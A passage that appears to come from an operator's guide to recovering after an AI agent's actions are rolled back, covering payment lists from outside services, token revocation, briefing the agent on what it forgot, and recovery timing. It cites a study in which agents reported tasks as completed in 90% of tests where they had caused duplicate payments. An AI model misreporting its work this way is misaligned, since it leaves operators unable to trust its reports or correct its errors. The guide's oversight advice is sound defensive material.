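The list should come from the outside services, because the agent's own account is unreliable even without a rollback. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the tests where they had caused a duplicate. The operator should also check the bank's list more than once, because a payment from 10:39 may still be in progress at 10:45.

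Revoking credentials matters as much as listing payments. The operator should cancel every token the agent held or created, including any the restore brought back, and check the restored systems for accounts that shouldn't exist. The agent can then start again with new credentials that cover only the remaining work. If the agent may have sent a secret to someone outside, the operator has to replace that secret everywhere it is used, which can take longer than restoring the data.

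After a rollback, the operator needs to tell the agent what it has forgotten. If the operator restores the 10:00 checkpoint without adding that the supplier has been paid, the agent will treat the invoice as unpaid. Facts that may have changed since 10:00, such as prices, recipients and the selected mailbox, also need to be rechecked.

The agent, and perhaps the shop, stays down during these checks. If the restore takes three hours and the recovery target is four, the shop's operator has one hour for them. A restore drill should therefore include the checks, with the searches prepared in advance and run under a login that the agent can't use.
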